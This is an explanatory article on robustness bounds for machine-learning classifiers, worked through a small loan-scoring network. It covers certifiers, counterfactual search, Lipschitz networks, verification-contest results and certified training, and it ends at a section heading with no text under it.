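# Certified and counterfactual robustness bounds for machine-learning models, compared with fairness and explanation toolkits

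## What a robustness bound is and which tools produce one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by animal or loan applications into approvals and denials. In machine learning, the sorting rule comes from example data, and engineers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of unseen test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure robustness, which is how much an input can change before the model's answer changes. One approved applicant might stay approved through any plausible change in savings, while another would be denied if their savings were rounded differently, yet both count equally toward accuracy.

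A robustness bound is a lower or upper limit on the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters a model's decision. Certifiers give a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size alters the decision. Counterfactual search gives an upper bound by finding a change that does. Fairness and explanation toolkits measure other things, so even a result that shows no problems leaves the size of the smallest such change unknown.

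### From adversarial examples to a radius

Research on robustness began with a security concern. In 2013, Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks by maliciously altering the input (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made image networks misclassify pictures by changing them in ways that people hardly perceive (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They found each change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause errors in a network trained on a different subset of the data.

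An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that makes the model err. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who stress that models give these wrong answers with high confidence. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi reproduce it in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Brau and colleagues describe adversarial changes as easy to compute but rare by chance unless they are large, so a long run of ordinary tests can miss them. They also point out that "attack", the field's term for any method of finding such changes, implies no intent. A faulty sensor or a typing error could in principle produce the same input.

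Whether a decision is robust depends on the threat model, which is the set of input changes under consideration, usually all changes up to a size ε in a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any one feature, the ℓ2 norm takes the straight-line distance, and the less common ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all features. With two features, the permitted inputs around an input x fill a square under ℓ∞, a circle under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1, as Li, Xie and Li illustrate in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness.

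The same number means different things in different norms. On images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move a single pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Neither norm describes what people notice or which changes occur in practice. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) call the proper choice of distance a difficult question but use standard norms for consistency with earlier work, as most of the field has done.

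Once the norm is fixed, every input x has a robustness radius, written r*(x): the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. In symbols,

r*(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all inputs x′ whose class differs from that of x.

This quantity has other names, including minimum adversarial distortion, the term Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

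### A loan score with a known radius

For a model small enough, one can work out the radius by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income x1 and savings x2, both standardised, so that 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score is

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4,

and the lender approves when f is above 0. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is the commonest building block of the networks that certifiers handle, and this score is itself a neural network, with two hidden units. For an applicant at (1, 0.5) it gives 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, an approval.

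The formula simplifies wherever x1 + x2 is positive, because ReLU(x1 + x2) is then just x1 + x2. If income exceeds savings, the other ReLU subtracts x1 − x2 and leaves 2·x2 − 0.4. If savings exceed income, it subtracts nothing and leaves x1 + x2 − 0.4. One expression covers both cases:

f(x) = x2 + min(x1, x2) − 0.4.

If both features can move by at most ε, savings and the smaller of the two features can each fall to 0.5 − ε but no further. The score therefore stays at or above 0.6 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.30. At ε = 0.30 the approval can fail, because lowering savings to 0.2 and leaving income unchanged gives a score of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and approval requires more than 0. So r*(1, 0.5) = 0.30 in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 radius is also 0.30, since the ℓ2 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size and the two are equal for this change, which involves savings alone.

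The lender's decision is far less sensitive to this applicant's income. With savings held at 0.5, income would have to drop by 1.1, to −0.1, before the lender refused.

### Bounds from below and from above

Such a calculation is rarely feasible for real networks, so most tools compute a bound instead. Deciding whether a ReLU network assigns a different class to any input within a given distance of the original is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

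A certificate guarantees that no change within the threat model alters the decision at a given input. If a certificate holds at size ε, then r*(x) is at least ε. Certifiers obtain these guarantees by reasoning about all permitted inputs together or, with a small chance of error, by sampling. A counterfactual is a generated input close to x that receives a different decision, so its distance from x is at least r*(x). Search programs find counterfactuals by trying and improving candidates. The term "counterfactual" implies no causal claim here, as Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) make clear in *CERTIFAI*, which describes a counterfactual tool of the same name. For example, "With savings of 0.2 the model would refuse" is a fact about the score and doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant spent the money.

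Suppose a certifier proves that the loan approval holds for changes up to 0.10, and a crude search that changes only income finds the refusal at (−0.1, 0.5). Both results are correct, and together they place the radius between 0.10 and 1.1. A better proof method would raise the lower bound towards 0.30, and a better search would bring the upper bound down to 0.30.

Certifiers and searches both give proof only when they succeed. The certificate at 0.10 proves that no change up to 0.10 turns the approval into a refusal, including changes that some future attack might find. If the same certifier fails at 0.25, the result is inconclusive. The approval is in fact stable there, but the method was too loose to prove it. Li and colleagues note that "not verified" can mean either a fragile decision or a weak method. A search succeeds when it finds a refusal, and the one at (1, 0.1) proves that the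 radius is no more than 0.40. A search that covers changes up to 0.35 and finds nothing has missed refusals that exist, but its user cannot distinguish this result from that of searching a region that contains none.

A failed search for an adversarial change does not prove that none exists. Carlini and colleagues count seven defences that ICLR, a leading conference, accepted in 2018 and that other researchers soon showed to be vulnerable. Each had looked sound because the attacks available then failed against it. Cohen and colleagues write that, for a defence without a proof, one can report at most that a specific attack found no adversarial change.

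A counterfactual also has the advantage that anyone can check it by running the model. The yearly contest for neural-network verifiers relies on this in its rules, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, which is the verification term for a counterfactual inside the threat model. It earns nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if and only if its counterexample passes their check.

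### Sound and complete verifiers, and the size of the gap

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose decision can be changed within the threat model. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. Many practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, so their certificates are reliable but they may leave some inputs undecided however long they run. Under a time limit, a complete certifier also leaves some inputs undecided, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

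A verifier that is both sound and complete can narrow the bounds on r*(x) until they nearly meet. Carlini and colleagues did this for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units that classifies small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They started with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to the distance of an adversarial example found by a strong attack. They then ran the verifier at distances in between, raising the lower bound or reducing the upper one after each result, until the two were within 0.001. Under ℓ∞, 38 of 90 searches finished. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038, and the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. In many individual cases across their experiments, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best distance, because the attack had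 stopped at a local minimum.

Certified lower bounds have tended to be much further from the true radius than the upper bounds found by attacks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) bounded the radius from both sides on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training (learning from adversarial examples generated during training), the upper bounds from an attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. For networks trained to be certifiable, the ratio was below 1.5. Telling which bound is looser requires the exact radius. Tjeng and colleagues computed it for small MNIST networks and found that the best certified ℓ∞ bound was less than half the true radius, while the attack's error was 12%. This suggests that most of the gap came from loose certified bounds, at least on networks small enough for the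 exact radius to be computed.

Those measurements are old, and verifiers have improved a good deal since. But De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still reports that verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time. Li and colleagues also report that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network.

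### Certified accuracy, and why a stable decision may be wrong

Bounds at single inputs can be combined into a score for a whole model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a certifier certifies at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after a particular search for changes that cause errors, is an upper bound.

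Tjeng and colleagues report all three figures for one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A strong attack produced errors on 4.11% of test images, and earlier certificates guaranteed an error rate of at most 5.82%. True robust accuracy therefore lay between 94.18% and 95.89%. Their complete verifier resolved every image and found an error rate of 4.38%, or 95.62% robust accuracy. On an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on some images and could only place the error rate between 4.21% and 7.21%.

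A certified accuracy means little without its radius and norm. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the best classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The kind of accuracy a table reports matters just as much. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that keep 27–64% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, against 82–94% on unaltered images. The figures under attack are upper bounds, because adding a stronger attack to the test could lower them but never raise them.

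A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, if the applicant at (1, 0.5) would default on the loan, the approval is a mistake, but the proof that no change below 0.30 would reverse it is still valid. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, which is possible because the correct labels are known. A new applicant's label is not yet known, so a certificate can only guarantee that the prediction is stable.

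The same distinction separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples, since an adversarial example must be an error and a counterfactual need not be. Not everyone accepts this. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent because the search for either looks for the smallest change that produces a different output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies with a thought experiment about a digit classifier that is always right. A nearby image that it classifies as a 9 instead of a 3 is a proper counterfactual, but no adversarial example exists because the classifier makes no errors.

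Freiesleben seems right about the terminology, but the distinction makes no difference for bounding r*(x), because either object is an input at a known distance with a different decision. It matters when someone has to interpret a small radius. If the applicant with savings of 0.2 would fail to repay, the refusal is correct, and a radius of 0.30 means only that the approved applicant is fairly near a sensible boundary. If that applicant would repay, the same 0.30 is the distance to a mistake. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge of who repays.

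### Toolkits that measure one property

Much of the software for checking models produces neither kind of bound. Single-dimension toolkits, such as fairness toolkits and explanation toolkits, each report on only one property of a model. Fairness toolkits compute group fairness metrics, which compare outcomes or error rates between groups of people, such as the approval rates of women and men. Explanation toolkits compute feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one decision. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known attribution methods.

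Sharma and colleagues built CERTIFAI because such tools cover one concern each. Their table compares eight methods on explainability, fairness and robustness, and marks only CERTIFAI as covering all three. LIME, for instance, is marked for explainability alone. The table is a useful overview, but its creators had a tool to promote, and it doesn't rate the strength of the evidence each method provides. Three of the methods are marked for robustness, but none of them can prove that a decision is stable. CERTIFAI issues no certificates; it searches for counterfactuals, which yield upper bounds. The attack that Carlini and colleagues compared with proven minima also yields upper bounds. Weng and colleagues describe their CLEVER score as an estimate of the lower bound, and an estimate may be too high.

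A group statistic can fail to reflect the radius at all. If the constant in the loan score formula rises from 0.4 to 0.99, the applicant at (1, 0.5) scores 0.01 and still gets the loan. This applicant's contribution to every approval rate does not change, but the radius shrinks from 0.30 to 0.005.

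## Proofs that no small change alters a network's decision

Deterministic certifiers, whose proofs involve no sampling, calculate a floor under the score for all permitted inputs at once. If the floor is above 0, the decision cannot change. Certifiers differ in how close this floor is to the model's true lowest score and in how long the calculation takes. For the loan applicant at (1, 0.5), the lowest score under ℓ∞ changes of up to ε is 0.6 − 2ε, which reaches 0 at the true radius of 0.30. Faster methods calculate a lower floor and so certify a smaller radius.

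### Interval bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed output ranges by passing input ranges through a network layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bounds, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron.

In the loan example, income runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and savings from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε. One hidden neuron receives their sum, which runs from 1.5 − 2ε to 1.5 + 2ε. The other receives income minus savings, which runs from 0.5 − 2ε to 0.5 + 2ε. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range. The score adds the sum neuron and subtracts the difference neuron, so the worst case pairs the lowest value of the sum neuron with the highest value of the difference neuron:

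f ≥ (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) − 0.4 = 0.6 − 4ε.

This floor is positive for ε below 0.15, which is half the true radius. The method misses the other half because it treats the two neurons as independent. The sum neuron is lowest when income is 1 − ε, and the difference neuron is highest when income is 1 + ε, but no applicant can have both incomes at once. The same error recurs at every layer of a deep network, and if the network was trained in the ordinary way, the ranges often become too wide to prove anything.

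Interval bounds are attractive because they are fast to compute. For a network of l layers with w neurons each, Li and colleagues put the computation time on the order of l·w², the same order as running the network.

### Linear relaxation of ReLU

Linear relaxation computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's output, as linear functions of the inputs rather than as two numbers. Because the bounds are written in terms of the inputs, terms that involve the same input can cancel when the certifier later combines neurons.

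Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If the whole range is on one side of 0, ReLU is already linear there. Only a neuron whose range includes both signs needs an approximation. The certifier then bounds ReLU from above by its chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

From below it uses a line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1.

For the loan applicant, both neurons stay on as long as ε is at most 0.25. The score is then exactly 2·x2 − 0.4, the income terms cancel, and the floor is the true minimum of 0.6 − 2ε. Beyond 0.25 the difference neuron can switch off, so the certifier needs the chord, with l = 0.5 − 2ε and u = 0.5 + 2ε. The resulting linear function is lowest where income and savings both fall by ε. At that corner the difference is still 0.5, and the chord's height is (0.5 + 2ε)·2ε/4ε, or 0.25 + ε. The floor becomes

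f ≥ (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.25 + ε) − 0.4 = 0.85 − 3ε,

which is positive for ε below 0.283. At ε = 0.29 the floor is −0.02 and the proof fails, although the model's lowest score there is +0.02. The chord overstates the difference neuron's output at that corner by 0.04, which is just enough to spoil the result.

Computing bounds this tight takes time on the order of l·w³. One variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the lower slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound as far as it can. Solving a full linear program gives still tighter bounds but is slower. All methods that relax one neuron at a time share a limit on tightness, the barrier in the title of Salman and colleagues' paper. Methods that relax several neurons together can exceed this limit, with a running time that Li and colleagues describe as adjustable, from l·w³ up to exponential.

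### CNN-Cert and convolutional networks

Much of the early work on linear relaxation dealt with fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which slide the same small filter across the picture. A certifier can rewrite a convolution as a fully connected layer, but the resulting table of weights is huge and mostly zeros.

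Boopathy, Weng and colleagues removed this waste in *CNN-Cert* (2019) by showing that upper and lower linear bounds passed through a convolutional layer can themselves be written as convolutions. The certifier can therefore use small filters instead of building the large table. Starting from the output, it substitutes the bounds of one block into those of the next until only the network's input remains, then calculates the worst case within the permitted distance. The method also handles max-pooling, batch normalisation, residual connections and activation functions other than ReLU.

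The CNN-Cert paper reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin and 11 times over CROWN, two earlier linear-relaxation certifiers, and 366 times over a method based on linear-programming duality. The certified radii were similar or better. CNN-Cert is still an incomplete method. On the loan score it would use the same chord and fail in the same way at 0.29, because its contribution is to make linear relaxation fast enough for more realistic networks.

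### Branch and bound

The certifier needs the chord only while it hasn't determined whether a neuron is on or off. Branch and bound removes this uncertainty by treating the two cases separately.

At ε = 0.29, only the difference neuron can be either on or off. If it is on, the score is 2·x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.02. If it is off, the score is x1 + x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.52. Both lower bounds are positive, so the approval is certified at 0.29, and the same argument works for every ε below 0.30.

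On larger networks, the program works in a loop. It computes a floor by linear relaxation and stops if the floor is positive. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem in two and computes a floor for each half. It discards the halves it can prove and keeps splitting the rest, stopping early if it finds a real counterexample. The method is complete because, after enough splits, no undecided neurons remain and each piece of the problem is linear. For networks with only a few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead of the neurons.

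The number of pieces can double with each split, so tight lower bounds matter as much as fast hardware. α,β-CROWN, the program that has won the recent verification contests, uses each assumption that a neuron is "on" or "off" directly in its bound propagation and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states.

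### Exact solving and its cost

Exact solvers use a general constraint-solving algorithm to answer the whole question. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It starts with values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some ReLU relations, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

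Its test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft on a collision course. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

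Mixed-integer programming, the method behind Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, describes each undecided neuron by a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For an input z between l and u, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a can also be a fraction, they allow exactly the region between ReLU and its chord, so linear relaxation is the same program without the whole-number requirement. For the loan score, the solver has one switch to set, and it finds the true minimum of 0.6 − 2ε. It certifies every ε below 0.30, and at 0.30 it returns the applicant with savings of 0.2 as a counterexample.

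Li and colleagues list worst-case running times that show what exactness costs:

| Method | Floor under the loan score | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Order of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.6 − 4ε | 0.15 | l·w² |
| Linear relaxation | 0.85 − 3ε (for ε above 0.25) | 0.283 | l·w³ |
| Branch and bound, exact solving | 0.6 − 2ε | 0.30 | 2^(l·w) |

The exponential entry reflects the problem's NP-completeness, which Katz and co-workers proved. Edoardo Manino's contest problems, which turn logical formulas into networks, show why the problem is hard. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", a neuron can compute ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable penalise values strictly between 0 and 1. The network can produce a certain output if and only if some assignment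 makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all such formulas quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. The result concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still settle many practical problems quickly.

### Lipschitz certificates

A different kind of certificate avoids analysing the region around each input. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change: if the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most L·d. A score of 0.6 therefore cannot reach 0 until the input has moved by at least 0.6/L. In general,

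certified radius = margin / L,

where the margin is the winning class's lead. For a classifier with a separate score for each class, the ℓ2 version also divides by √2, because the winner's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. Once L is known, Brau and colleagues note, a certificate costs a single run of the model.

A useful L is hard to find. An easy upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. Under ℓ∞, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, which is 2 for both the hidden and output layers of the loan score. ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is 4, so the certified radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15, no better than interval bounds. The score's true ℓ∞ constant is 2, which would give a radius of 0.30, but it can't be found by multiplying the layers' constants.

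Under ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change. Both layers have a constant of √2, so the product is 2 and the radius is 0.6/2 = 0.30. The product is exact for this network because the hidden layer's two rows of weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and equally long. The layer therefore stretches changes by the same factor in every direction, so the calculation doesn't count any stretching that cannot occur.

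Trained networks rarely have such tidy weights, and the product over many layers is usually far too large. A large margin alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. In Brau and colleagues' comparison of two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, which drops to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

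### Layers built to have constant 1

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, are the natural choice for the weights. In the loan example, dividing the weights of both layers by √2 makes the hidden layer orthogonal and, if the constant term is also halved from 0.4 to 0.2, halves the score. No decision changes, and the applicant's new score of 0.30 equals the ℓ2 radius.

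Designers keep the weights orthogonal during training in three ways. Some add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which is simple but leaves the Lipschitz constant only approximately 1. Others train free parameters θ and calculate the weights from them with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. This requires evaluating the formula throughout training. A third group changes the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

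*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this last approach to build much larger networks. Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. An exact step between orthogonal matrices requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. *LipNeXt* uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series, which are accurate enough because large models train with very small steps. A correction at the end of each training epoch removes the accumulated error.

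LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a filter applied separately to each channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, assuming the image wraps around at its edges. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position, leaves others in place, and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it cannot enlarge a change either.

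The resulting models have up to two billion parameters. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 percentage points.

### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, don't fit this scheme because no single L covers all inputs under any of the usual norms. Their attention layers multiply the vectors of every pair of tokens (pieces of the input) and use the results to set how much weight each token receives. A product of two inputs has no fixed maximum rate of change. The slope of z², for instance, is 2z, which grows without limit as z grows. Similarly, the larger the token vectors in attention, the more a small change can alter the weights,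 which then multiply the vectors themselves.

Limiting the inputs to a bounded range, such as valid pixel values, makes the constant finite, though it may still be too large for a useful certificate. One modified layer compares tokens by their squared distance instead of their product, but its constant grows with sequence length. LipsFormer replaces every transformer component with a Lipschitz substitute, including layer normalisation, which can amplify changes without limit as the variation within a token approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

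Bound propagation can handle attention because it needs a lower bound only for the region around one input. The networks are still tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe two image transformers in the verification contest that have two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. The transformers' designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation, and the contest covers only ℓ∞ changes of 1/255.

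### What current verifiers can solve

The yearly contest best shows how these methods perform on a common set of problems. The main track in 2025 had 16 benchmarks, which covered image robustness, aircraft control, malware detection and other applications. Each problem had its own time limit, and the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem was scored as in the 2026 contest, so one wrong answer cancelled 15 correct ones. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the others received a proportionate share.

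Seven tools completed the evaluation. The table gives two counts of wrong results because the organisers checked counterexamples in two ways:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong results, strict check | Wrong results, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
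| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The organisers used two checks because some counterexamples failed when replayed on other hardware. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so an input that barely crossed the decision boundary on a competitor's machine could fall short of it on the organisers'. The strict check rejected such inputs, while the lenient one accepted any that missed by no more than a millionth. Each extra counterexample it accepted could cause another tool's proof of the same property to be counted as wrong, so part of the increase in the last column reflects rounding and not necessarily faulty reasoning.

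SobolBox is a special case because it relies on search rather than proof. It samples the input region, looks for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so its many wrong results come from failed searches.

The organisers changed the rule for July 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output misses the violation by up to 0.0001, it still earns points, but it can no longer overturn another tool's proof. The main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 3,164 solved and 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved, 2,278.6 points and no wrong results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude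 Code.

Other tools had more results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, after a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

Participants propose the problems and choose time limits to suit, so the winner's 94% success rate doesn't measure the share of real decisions that verifiers can settle. The results do give a rough idea of what branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then linear relaxation, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Some of that gap arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, simple methods already seem to be good at finding violations.

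### Certified training and its price

Verifiers do much better on networks trained to be verified. In certified training based on interval bounds, the training program calculates a lower bound on the margin for each example and adjusts the weights to raise it. As a result, bounds that take little compute are tight for the trained network.

The loan score illustrates how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the lender replaces it with the simpler score ReLU(2·x2) − 0.4, which ignores income. For the applicant at (1, 0.5), interval bounds now give a floor of 0.6 − 2ε and certify the full radius of 0.30. But an applicant with income of −0.2 and savings of 0.5, whom the original score refuses, now gets the loan. If the original refusal was right, the lender has given up accuracy for a model that is easier to prove things about. Certified training makes the same kind of trade-off across millions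 of weights, because it discourages the cancellations between neurons that interval bounds cannot capture.

The contest organisers' figures for certifiably trained networks show the size of the exchange. The networks are small convolutional ones, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each test image:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
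| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, by about 26 percentage points. At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the time limit may explain this. If the wide network were robust on all its undecided images, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network.

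Two recent papers, De Palma's and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), try to reduce this trade-off by distillation, in which a certifiable network learns from a teacher network. In De Palma's paper, the teacher is empirically robust. De Palma also notes that Lipschitz-based networks have the best results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, so the 35.49% in the table is not the best available at that radius.

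Lipschitz networks need their own form of certified training, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself produce large margins. Their loss functions penalise any example whose margin is too small for the target radius, and a larger target radius usually lowers clean accuracy. Among models trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images, LipNeXt has 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. AOL, an older design, has a higher certified accuracy of 49.0% at that radius but only 71.6% clean accuracy.

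### The best results as of 2026

LipNeXt has the highest deterministic certified accuracies reported for ℓ2 changes on both standard datasets. A version with 512 million parameters, trained with extra images from a generative model, reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These changes are small: an ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

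On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt models have a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy, and 22.4% at a radius of 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The result at radius 1 is 8 points above the best earlier Lipschitz network. At 36/255 the lead is 0.5 points over an earlier network, BRONet, which is smaller than the 3 points Hu and colleagues highlight. BRONet was trained with generated images and LipNeXt used none on ImageNet, so the comparison isn't quite even. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 result of 49% at a radius of 0.5 is still well ahead of these figures, but it comes from randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is statistical.

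Later work doesn't clearly change the ranking. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 than the methods in Li and colleagues' benchmark. That benchmark is older than LipNeXt, so the result doesn't show whether the new method or LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy.

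Accuracy under attack is much higher. The best CIFAR-10 model that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The list in *VanillaBench* ends at 64%, so it omits this model. On ImageNet, the same list reaches 64% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. These ℓ∞ figures can't be compared with LipNeXt's, which are for ℓ2 changes.

On CIFAR-10, the fair comparison is between 74% accuracy under attack and about 35% certified accuracy, both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Most of this gap comes from training, not from weak verifiers. α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of images undecided on the standard-width network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, and even a perfect verifier could add almost nothing to its certified accuracy. The 74% model learned from 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and nothing in its training favoured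 weights that are easy to analyse. Its true robust accuracy may well be close to 74%, but current verifiers cannot establish this in any reasonable time.

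## Guarantees from random sampling

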